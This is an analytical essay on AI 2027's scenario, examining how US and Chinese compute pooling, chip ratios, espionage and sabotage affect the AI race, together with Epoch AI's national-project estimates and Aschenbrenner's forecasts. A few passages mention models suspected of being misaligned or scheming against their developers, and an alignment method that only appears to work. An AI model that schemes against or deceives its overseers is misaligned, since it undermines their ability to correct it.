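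### Which country's pooling matters more

The scenario doesn't include a version in which China never pools its compute, but Dean's forecast can be used for a rough estimate. The Big Four Chinese companies own 8% of the world's compute in December 2027. If the four were equal in size, the leading Chinese project would have 2%.

| | US not merged (20%) | US merged (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **China not pooled (2%)** | 10 | 25 |
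| **China pooled (10%)** | 2 | 5 |

China's pooling is the assumption that changes the US–China compute ratio most. It divides the ratio by five, whether or not the United States merges its projects, while the American merger multiplies it by only 2.5. If both countries pool, the ratio is 5, half of what it would be if neither did.

This result depends on the invented 2% share for China's leading company. The American merger has a smaller effect partly because OpenBrain already has 29% of US compute, while the even split gives China's leader only 20% of Chinese compute. If China's market were as concentrated as America's, its leader would have 2.9% of the world total, and China's pooling would divide the ratio by 3.5. Pooling would matter equally in the two countries if China's leader had 4% of the world total, or 40% of Chinese compute. The 2% could also be too high. With DeepSeek's share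 of barely 1%, the top row would rise to 20 and 50.

DeepCent has less compute than OpenBrain in all four cases. Pooling determines the size of the American advantage in chips, but China can't catch up by pooling alone, because all of its compute together is only half of OpenBrain's.

### Changing the national shares

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If China's share in 2027 is 5% instead of 10%, and the leading company's share also halves, every ratio doubles:

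| | US not merged (20%) | US merged (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **China not pooled (1%)** | 20 | 50 |
| **China pooled (5%)** | 4 | 10 |

China's pooling still matters twice as much as the US merger. But the United States has much less need to merge, because OpenBrain already has four times DeepCent's compute, nearly the advantage the merger gives it in the scenario. If DeepCent is counted as using only 75% of China's 5%, OpenBrain has 5.3 times its compute without the merger and 13.3 times with it.

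A weaker American leader would have the opposite effect. If two American companies each had 15%, the ratio would be 1.5 against a pooled China with 10% and 1.25 against Dean's 12%. A merger that brought one of them to 50% would raise the ratio from 1.25 to 4.2, a larger gain than in the scenario.

The gap is narrowest if American compute is split evenly among the leading developers. Dean expects the top five to have 65% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, which would give each 13%, barely more than China's 12%. Without government involvement, the American advantage over a pooled China therefore depends heavily on the market producing a clear leader.

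### How compute turns into faster research

Doubling compute may not double the speed of research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the effect by informally polling six AI safety researchers on how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, and the range was 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the estimate to 40%, a figure they call speculative, because researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute.

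If every tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same factor, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.4. Under that rule, OpenBrain would be 1.3 times as fast as DeepCent with twice its compute, and 1.9 times as fast with five times its compute. The merger would give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute as it had before, making its research 1.4 times as fast.

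Even that may be too high for human researchers. In the same polls, the six safety researchers gave a median speedup of 1.18x from having ten times more compute, and the median among 185 people on Twitter was between 1.2x and 2x. At those rates, the merger would make OpenBrain's research only about 7% to 32% faster.

Human researchers spend much of their time writing code, and the chips do less valuable work in the meantime. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this changes once AI can do all the coding. Today, a company that gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth might make that team 1.5 times as fast. With superhuman coders, the same increase in compute could make the team about five times as fast, because the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended. Speed would then rise almost in proportion to compute, at least for the most important project.

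A proportional rule also fits the scenario's text. In August, DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit." The merger speeds up OpenBrain's research by a factor of 2.5 under the proportional rule and 1.4 under the other.

Research also depends on how much of a project's compute goes to experiments, not on the total. Dean expects the leading company to raise that share from 14% in early 2027 to 35% by the end of the year. This 2.5-fold increase is as large as the one from the merger, and OpenBrain can make it without taking over anyone's data centers.

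DeepCent could also close much of the gap by running experiments on the compute that would otherwise serve customers. Dean projects that in the third quarter of 2027, the leader will use 28% of its compute for experiments and 18% for serving customers. If DeepCent divided its compute similarly but served no customers, it could use 46% of its 10% share of the world's compute, or 4.6%, for experiments. OpenBrain would use 28% of its 20% share, or 5.6%, which is about 1.2 times as much as DeepCent instead of twice as much.

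Kokotajlo and Lifland's main calculation holds the supply of hardware fixed, so it can't establish how much the merger helps. They say they had no time to model increases in training and experiment compute, among other things, and warn that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

### Why the multipliers don't follow the compute ratio

This table compares the scenario's AI R&D progress multipliers with the compute ratios. The November multipliers are inferred. 250 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the kind of AI OpenBrain has by then, and 25 is OpenBrain's multiplier from three months earlier.

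| Date and ending | Compute ratio | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's divided by DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027, before the split | 2 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| November 2027, race | 2 | about 250 | about 25 | about 10 |
| December 2027, slowdown | 5 | similar | similar | about 1 |
| February 2028, slowdown | 5 | 200 | 150 | 1.33 |

No single rule can convert these compute ratios into the differences in the last column. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in August but a roughly tenfold one in November, and a ratio of 5, which should help OpenBrain more, corresponds to a much smaller difference.

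The main reason is that the multiplier measures how good a company's AI is at research, which depends on everything the company has achieved so far. More compute changes how quickly the AI improves. By August 2027, OpenBrain has had more compute than DeepCent for a long time. Its advantage is larger in February 2028, but the two projects were level only about two months earlier, so that advantage has had little time to produce results.

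The August figures also repeat information already in the two-month lag. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent's 10 in August puts it where OpenBrain was two months before. The 2.5-fold difference reflects how much OpenBrain's AI improved over the summer and is not separate evidence about chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's technical definition of the multiplier also leaves out differences in compute. It assumes that every company's AI is used with OpenBrain's projected staff and compute, so DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is what its AI would achieve with those resources. They chose this definition so that the same AI would have the same multiplier everywhere, but were unsure whether it was the best choice.

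Taken strictly, the definition of the multipliers conflicts with the claim that DeepCent moves at half of OpenBrain's pace. The difference in AI alone would put DeepCent at 40% of that pace, and applying the 0.4 rule to its having half the compute would lower this to about 30%. AI 2027 probably uses the multipliers more loosely, as rough measures of each project's speed.

### From compute to months of lead

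The lags give a fairer test of compute because they show how long each project takes to make the same progress. In August, DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June. In the race ending, it is three months behind in November, at OpenBrain's August level. DeepCent therefore takes three months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. OpenBrain is 1.5 times as fast at the same stage, between the 1.3 that the 0.4 rule gives and the 2 that the proportional rule gives.

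This check is rough because the scenario rounds lags to whole months. DeepCent is still two months behind in September and October, and falls three months behind only in November.

The same reasoning gives estimates for other compute ratios. If DeepCent takes *k* times as long as OpenBrain to make the same progress, its lag grows by 1 − 1/*k* months every month. The table starts with the two-month lag in August and shows the lag three months later under both rules.

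| Compute ratio | Case | Lag in November, 0.4 rule | Lag in November, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only China pools | 2.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 5 | Both pool | 3.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 10 | Neither pools | 3.8 months | 4.7 months |
| 25 | Only the US pools | 4.2 months | 4.9 months |

If the White House had carried out its merger plan in August, the United States would have gained a little under a month of lead by November. The US lead is about a month and a half longer in its best case than in its worst. The differences can't get much larger in so short a time, because even if DeepCent stopped work completely, it would fall only three months further behind.

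However, a month's lead matters a lot during this takeoff, because OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 25 to about 250 between August and November in the race ending. Defense officials in the scenario worry that a six-month lead could leave the trailing country defenseless against cyberattacks, and at that speed a much shorter lead might be enough.

### Stolen weights, model design and sabotage

The theft of Agent-2 does more for DeepCent than pooling does over the same few months. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. It steals the model in February 2027 and has it running well about a month later, and OpenBrain has had it only since January. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its AI in August would have been about as good as OpenBrain's was in February, and its multiplier would have been about 3 instead of 10.

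DeepCent then keeps its lag to about two months until August, despite having half of OpenBrain's compute. Espionage probably helps here too, because China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy at OpenBrain. After that, DeepCent has to rely on its own models, so its smaller supply of compute should matter more.

Model design can also outweigh a large difference in compute. In the slowdown ending, switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 cuts OpenBrain's research multiplier from 70 to 20 on the same chips. Under the 0.4 rule, OpenBrain would need about 23 times as much compute to make up for this 3.5-fold drop, but the merger provides only 2.5 times as much. OpenBrain recovers mainly by developing better models that are still safe.

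Sabotage is the third cause. By December 2027, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, rising to 40% by February 2028. Chinese attacks also slow OpenBrain, but less. A 25% slowdown sets DeepCent back a quarter of a month every month, about as much as having half of OpenBrain's compute would under the 0.4 rule.

Compute and pooling both affect how well sabotage works. OpenBrain can run hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan attacks, and it gets better at planning them as its lead grows. Centralizing gave China better security sooner but also created a single point of failure. DeepCent responds by adding internal checks and repeatedly testing datasets for American tampering, which takes time even when an attack fails.

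Despite these advantages, OpenBrain's lead in February 2028 looks surprisingly small. Its January model, Safer-2, is about as capable as the October version of Agent-4, so its multiplier should be near 70. If the multiplier grew by a constant percentage each day to reach 200 a month later, OpenBrain would have passed DeepCent's 150 only about eight days before reaching 200.

A compute ratio of 5 and the sabotage should have given OpenBrain a longer lead. Under the 0.4 rule, DeepCent would advance at only 30% to 40% of OpenBrain's speed, so it should be over two weeks behind even if the projects were level just one month earlier. Either the AI Futures Project was cautious about the value of the merger, or DeepCent has an advantage that the scenario doesn't explain.

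### How the merger pays for the slowdown

When OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, it gives up about three months of progress. Its multiplier was 25 in August, and Safer-1 has only just reached 20 in early November. DeepCent was two months behind before the slowdown, so the American lead is gone by December.

The merger comes too late to protect that lead, but it helps OpenBrain build a new one. Without the merger, OpenBrain would still have twice DeepCent's compute and could expect to move ahead again, gaining about a quarter of a month every month by the 0.4 rule. The merger raises that rate to almost half a month. The faster recovery matters to the White House, which believes the US must not stay level with China for long.

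More compute also leaves room for safety work. If OpenBrain has *R* times DeepCent's compute, it can divert 1 − 1/*R* of its chips from making AI more capable and still have as many left as DeepCent has in total. That share is 50% before the merger and 80% after it. But before the slowdown, OpenBrain wasn't using the room it already had, because it lacked time and willingness more than chips. Dean expects only 3% of the leading company's internal work on data, experiments and automated research to go to alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend.

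The merger may help OpenBrain as much by adding people as by adding compute. In October, OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers inside its most secret project, and it then brings in several dozen from outside. Hundreds more join during December, shortly after the merger brings in much of the other companies' staff. They use Safer-1 to test many ideas quickly, and within about a month they have Safer-2, which is both aligned and more capable. The AI Futures Project also says their varied views reduce groupthink.

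DeepCent has no such margin. Its leaders suspect their own model is misaligned, but slowing down would put them further behind a rival with five times the compute. So the party tells them to use an alignment method that wouldn't reduce performance much, and DeepCent picks one that seems to work but doesn't.

It also increases the danger of war. In December, China fears that the United States will turn its compute into a permanent lead. It wants both countries to slow down and considers war if Washington refuses. A merger meant only to protect a safer project would look much the same to Beijing as one meant to win the race.

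The scenario's case for an American merger depends heavily on its assumption that China pools its compute. If China's compute had instead been split evenly among the Big Four, OpenBrain would have had ten times the compute of China's largest project, twice the advantage that the merger gives it over a pooled DeepCent. OpenBrain could then have paused with much less risk, and the United States might not have needed the merger.

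### Disputes over how much compute matters

Some critics think compute matters far more than the AI Futures Project assumes. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe several versions of this objection. One is that bigger training runs contribute far more than better algorithms, and another is that enough compute for experiments matters much more than many good researchers. If these critics are right, a stolen model would help DeepCent only briefly, the compute ratio would largely decide the race, and the merger would matter more than the 0.4 rule suggests.

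Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute matters but reply that good researchers get much more out of the same chips. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one with only its best researchers and one with only average ones. The median answer was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast. This supports their view that better AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but the sample is very small.

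Forecasters also disagree about whether AI research speeds itself up. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this with *r*, the number of times the value of the AI's own research work doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips if *r* is above 1, but slows down if *r* is below 1. Their median estimate is 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2.

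Erdil and Barnett disagree, in a post arguing that AI's value will come mostly from broad use in the economy rather than from R&D. They think *r* is probably near or below 1, given the experiment compute and data that research needs. Even if *r* starts above 1, they expect it to fall soon, so that AI research would improve software efficiency less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that measuring efficiency misses abilities that older methods could never have reached. They expect *r* to stay well above 1.

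Pooling matters more if software gains are limited. If they stop at less than tenfold, a fivefold compute advantage is similar in size to everything automated research could add. If *r* is 4, a small early lead in research can grow quickly, and having the better model in the first few months matters more than having more chips.

Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, take experiment compute as a direct input. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both combine it with the share of research tasks that AI has automated to calculate how fast software improves. Such a model could in principle estimate what happens when one project goes from 20% to 50% of the world's compute, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's polls give only a rough idea.

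The length of the takeoff may matter even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is about four months to go from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined median of one year. If it took a year, the 0.4 rule would add nearly three months to DeepCent's lag at a compute ratio of 2 and nearly six months at a ratio of 5. A slower takeoff would make the American merger much more valuable, but it would also give China more time to get chips.

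## Epoch AI's estimate of a US national project

AI 2027's merger comes late in the scenario and leaves out some American compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a model the US government could train by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's private compute and spent on the scale of its most famous past projects.

Epoch AI estimates that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A FLOP is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the total measures the compute used to train a model. The largest run at the time of the estimate, for xAI's Grok 3, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the national project's run would be about 500 times larger.

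Berg and Ho estimate what a national project could feasibly do, assuming it had plenty of money and political support. They don't predict or recommend such a project.

### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

The idea already had some official backing. On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the top one was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no investment plan.

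A year later, in November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But its purpose is to use AI in science, not to build a bigger model. In July 2026, the Energy Department picked 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) puts the federal commitment at over $5 billion.

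Private companies contribute to the Genesis Mission voluntarily and keep control of their chips. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies made commitments in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The $2.4 billion total is about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for two months of computing.

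The commission's emphasis seems to have changed. Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners who discussed the AGI recommendation with Axios (2025), was the commission's vice chair by August 2026. He then called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

### Spending and pooling give similar totals

Berg and Ho estimate the project's compute in two ways, one of which starts with spending on past national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and the same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion a year. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% during the Apollo program, equivalent to about $244 billion today.

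Epoch AI assumes three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% of the money going to hardware. It prices an H100 at about $45,000 and assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The project would end up with chips that can do 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second, equal to about 17 million H100s.

The chips then spend 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on one training run. They reach 40% of their peak speed, and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles that speed:

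1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The result is proportional to spending, so the Manhattan Project's rate would give about 6 × 10²⁸.

The other estimate starts with the chips American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho calculate from Nvidia's revenue that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation. They project about another $230 billion a year. Pooling all of it would give the government the equivalent of 27 million H100s.

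Berg and Ho's text says that these chips could do a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but that doesn't follow from their other assumptions. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total should be:

27 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 = 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is close to Epoch AI's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at 64% of peak speed or keep running for about 160 days.

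Apollo-scale spending of $244 billion a year would have been only 6% more than the $230 billion that companies were already projected to spend. The government's main contribution would be to put the chips under one command.

### How much of the gain comes from pooling

Berg and Ho expect the full project to put AI about two years ahead of schedule. Pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and gain about a year, because the compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold each year.

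The estimate of two years may be a little high. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, they would reach about 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about nine times larger, or 1.6 years of growth at that rate. The uncorrected figure of 3 × 10²⁹ would give 1.9 years.

The source of the second year is also unclear. Berg and Ho seem to attribute it to government help such as money and power plants, but their pooling estimate reaches 27 million H100e without extra money. Much of the added gain probably comes from using every chip for the same training run. Their one-year estimate leaves the largest run's share of compute unchanged, while their headline figure raises it to 100%.

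Dean estimates that the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training through 2026, and that only part of that goes to its largest run. Raising the training share to 100% would multiply training compute by 2.5, but the project would have to stop its experiments and serve no customers for more than three months. One year is therefore the better estimate of the gain from pooling.

The merger in AI 2027 multiplies OpenBrain's compute by only 2.5. This table compares it with Berg and Ho's estimate and with what full pooling would have done at the end of 2025:

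| Case | Leader's share of US compute before pooling | After pooling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | 20% to 25% (implied) | 100% | 4 to 5 times |
| AI 2027 | 29% | 71% | 2.5 times |
| End of 2025 | about 14% | 100% | about 7 times |

The last row compares OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e with the roughly 12 million that would be running in the United States if the country had 75% of the world's total.

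OpenBrain gains less partly because it already has so much compute. Even if it took all American compute, its total would be only 3.5 times as large. The rest of the difference arises because the merger leaves out 29% of US compute.

### The power estimate is too low

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City's average use. They assume all the chips are on one site, the hardest case because so much electricity has to reach one place.

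Berg and Ho still don't expect power to be a bottleneck. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas plants for 2027, and they think the government could concentrate these plants in one area for about $8 billion. The government could also expand the data center projects at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. Bringing either up to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

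But 7.4 GW comes to only 274 watts per H100e. Dean expects 550 watts in 2027, which would double the total to about 15 GW.

The low figure probably comes from how Berg and Ho treat utilization. By their numbers, an H100 draws 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and cooling adds 10%. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW. To run on 7.4 GW, the project's chips would have to be five times as efficient as H100s, a gain that would take almost five years at the 40% a year they assume.

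However, Epoch AI's assumptions about power also include 40% utilization. If they multiplied the 38 GW by 0.4, the chips would only need to be about twice as efficient, which is much more plausible for chips shipped through 2027. But a chip working at 40% of its peak speed uses far more than 40% of its peak power, because it still draws a lot of power while it moves data or waits for other chips. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18.5 GW, even with the more efficient chips.

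The single site looks much harder to build at 15 GW. The planned gas plants couldn't power it, and Homer City would need about 22% of Pennsylvania's generating capacity instead of 6%.

Berg and Ho also expect the Defense Production Act to let the government requisition power plants. The act's power to take property has expired, so the government would have to use priority and allocation orders. These could put the project first in line for turbines but are a weaker basis for taking over a plant.

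None of this rules out pooling, because chips in companies' data centers already have electricity. A project that left them there, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, would mainly need good connections between sites. New data centers could still be late. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

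### War, testing time and chip prices

A national project might start because of a war, perhaps over Taiwan. Berg and Ho point out that a war could make the government much more willing to pay for the project while cutting off the chips it needs. The government could still pool the chips already in the United States, but those might be all it had, and reaching 27 million H100e would require deliveries to continue through 2027.

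Developers also usually take time to test new methods at smaller scales before they risk a huge run, and they have to wait for the results of each test. Berg and Ho suggest this may be part of why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A 500-fold jump in under three years would leave little time for these tests, however many chips the project had.

Berg and Ho also leave out the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices. This matters mainly if the government tries to buy $244 billion of chips a year on top of the orders companies have already placed, rather than taking over those orders, because the supply can't grow quickly. In a separate essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building an advanced one takes four or five. A project that started in mid-2025 couldn't have had chips from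 a new factory by the end of 2027, so much of the extra money would have gone into higher prices.

The same essay estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's compute. It says an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten them, and xAI did build its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. But there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

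### Compute growth since July 2025

The United States has probably already passed the 27 million H100e that Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027. If 75% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were American and the total then grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, the US passed 27 million around August 2026. If installation took three months, those chips were running by November.

At that rate, the country would have about 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, nearly four times the estimate. Under Berg and Ho's formula, that would be enough for a training run of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Limited power supply could well keep the real number lower. At 550 watts each, 100 million H100e would need 55 GW, while Goldman Sachs forecasts 66 GW for all US data centers in 2027, including those that do no AI work.

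The estimate was low partly because it counted only Nvidia's chips. Google's own chips made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, according to Berg and Ho. Adding them would bring the total to 36 million, so most of the difference must come from faster growth.

AI spending has also passed that of the historical projects used for comparison. Epoch AI expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. That is nearly four times Apollo's share of GDP, and private companies are paying for most of it.

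A project with 27 million H100e would therefore no longer be unusually large. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year. If it does so again in 2026 and 2027, OpenAI alone will have about 28 million H100e, while Dean forecasts 20 million. Pooling all 100 million would still give the project 3.6 to 5 times as much compute as OpenAI, which is about the gain Berg and Ho expected, so their estimate of that gain has held up much better than their estimate of the total.

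### Whether one project would be faster than several

Berg and Ho assume that a merged project would use its chips as well as the companies did. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this. Pooled compute should speed up American progress, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. It might also provoke China to centralize its own AI work, try harder to steal models, or blockade Taiwan. The essay finds it unclear whether the US would end up faster, and leans against a single project because of the danger of concentrating so much power.

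Some of these reactions would matter less in AI 2027, where China pools its compute and steals a model before the American merger.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took a stronger position in the LessWrong discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, arguing that centralization would probably slow progress massively. Another commenter asked whether centralization had slowed the American nuclear program. Wentworth replied that almost nobody in the West was working on the bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the project created an effort instead of merging existing ones.

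Wentworth thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison. In the 1960s, many groups tried different designs and learned quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow.

A critic answered that fusion was simply hard. Today's startups depend on better magnets, materials and electronics, so the field may have centralized because small projects weren't working. Another commenter pointed out that many of these startups use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, and that researchers could have tried newer superconductors in tokamaks decades ago.

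The fusion case is suggestive but inconclusive for AI, because nobody knows how well the neglected designs would have worked. The more useful point is that the Manhattan Project's success is weak evidence about the effects of merging companies that are already making fast progress.

Xavier O'Rourke raised a more practical objection in the EA Forum discussion of the essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* He argued that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about things like hiring, data and which experiments to run. He thought a single national project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competing companies, and guessed that merging everything at once would slow AI down. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the essay, tentatively agreed but said that a large enough increase in compute could change her mind.

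The next table shows how much research speed a merged project could lose to bad management before it became slower than the leading company was on its own. It uses two estimates of the gain from pooling, AI 2027's 2.5-fold figure and the middle of Berg and Ho's range.

| How research speed depends on compute | 2.5 times the compute | 4.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute gives 1.18 times the speed (median poll answer for human researchers) | 6% | 10% |
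| 0.4 rule | 31% | 45% |
| Proportional | 60% | 78% |

When people do most of the research, even moderately worse management could cancel the benefit of pooling compute. Once AI does most of it, the project can be much more wasteful and still benefit. AI systems could also take over many of the small decisions that worry O'Rourke. The November 2027 merger in AI 2027 is therefore much easier to defend than one in 2025 would have been.

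The table leaves out the value of competition. A government that merged the companies early might also pick the wrong leader. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, but its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. If the government had given Anthropic's compute to OpenAI in 2025, that growth couldn't have happened.

Other commenters on LessWrong thought a single project might be faster. One argued that it could charge monopoly prices for its AI and pay researchers less because they would have nowhere else to work, which would leave more money for development. But the lack of competition would also reduce the pressure to improve.

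A merged project might also slow down deliberately. If its researchers saw signs that a model was scheming against them, they could stop and investigate without falling behind another American company. Davidson, the essay's other author, accepted that slowing down could allow more time for safety work but didn't want bureaucracy to cause the slowdown, because bureaucracy would also make the project less competent at that work.

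## Other scenarios and what they assume about pooling

The idea of an American national AI project was already well known when AI 2027 came out. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted one by 2027 or 2028. Later scenarios by other writers keep much of AI 2027's story but change who leads, cut off the supply of chips, or have the American and Chinese governments sign a treaty.

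### Aschenbrenner's government project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He then expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI progress will gradually convince leading scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems or helps novices make bioweapons, would then bring the government in. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI companies is fairly likely to be a major trigger. The White House waits longer in AI 2027, where the American merger comes nine months after China steals a model in February 2027.

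Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers, and doesn't expect literal nationalization. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

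Cloud providers own many of the chips that AI companies rent, which is a problem for pooling compute. AI 2027 mostly skips this problem, and including the cloud providers would solve it.

Aschenbrenner wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on), but he doesn't estimate its share of American compute or a compute ratio with China. His main argument for government control is security. He thinks private companies can't stop China from stealing their models, in which case having more chips wouldn't give the United States much of a lead.

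He also describes a dilemma much like the one in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Safety tests give ambiguous results, and the project has to decide whether to delay its next training run by three months just as it learns that China has stolen its latest model. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he trusts competing startups even less.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, extends the growth of the largest training clusters through 2030:

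| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | Billions of dollars |
| About 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| About 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| About 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion |

The 2026 row has held up well, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1 million H100e. Aschenbrenner underestimated total spending, however. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and the real figure is close to $1 trillion.

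The trillion-dollar cluster would need more than 20% of current US electricity production, and Aschenbrenner suggests it might take "a national consortium" to build. Even so, it wouldn't contain all of the nation's compute. He expects chipmakers to ship about 100 million H100e in 2028, ten times as many as the largest cluster would hold that year. He expects several hundred million in 2030, so the trillion-dollar cluster would use only part of one year's production.

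His figures also give a sense of how much time pooling could save. He estimates that companies shipped 5 to 10 million H100e in 2024, which would almost have been enough for the 2028 cluster if they had all gone to one place. Pooling them would have saved nearly four years, compared with the one year that Berg and Ho attribute to pooling. But this comparison uses the whole world's chips, and nobody could have found 10 GW of power for them in 2024.

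### Whether AI needs a Manhattan Project

One can accept Aschenbrenner's premises and still doubt that a national project will follow. Electricity, steel, explosives and computers were also powerful, spread quickly and became essential to every army, yet no government launched a Manhattan Project for any of them. Governments usually buy such things from private suppliers and keep only the last few steps secret. A country with plenty of electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their production.

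The disagreement is largely about how much work it takes to turn an AI model into a weapon. If a model needs special software, secret data and military equipment, the government can protect those and leave the data centers in private hands. If a stolen model is dangerous as soon as someone runs it, the government has to protect the model itself. AI 2027 is closer to the second view, because DeepCent gets Agent-2 running well about a month after stealing it.

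Even the second view supports guarding data centers more than merging them, because the government could impose strict security on several companies and let them keep competing. A merger needs another reason, such as a shrinking lead over China or a wish to slow down without being overtaken by a domestic competitor.

The government might also act too late. If AI can already do research by the time officials become alarmed, many companies may have the models and chips to continue without the government. Governments would have a better chance of acting in time if AI first became good at ordinary jobs and needed several more years, and much larger clusters, to become good at research.

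Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to the comparison more broadly and argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

### How the forecast stands in December 2026

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project has only just begun, and the United States doesn't have one. He expected a slow start, like that of the atomic bomb project. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

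The government's efforts so far are much smaller. In June 2026, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, described AI Forge, a forum for universities, leading AI companies and security officials. It focuses on problems that companies neglect because they see no quick profit in them. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry. At Berg and Ho's price of $45,000 per H100, the whole sum would buy about 3,300 chips.

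Politicians have become more open to public ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June President Trump welcomed the idea of the government owning part of them. In November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) called for the left to go further and expropriate the companies, though this is still only a demand.

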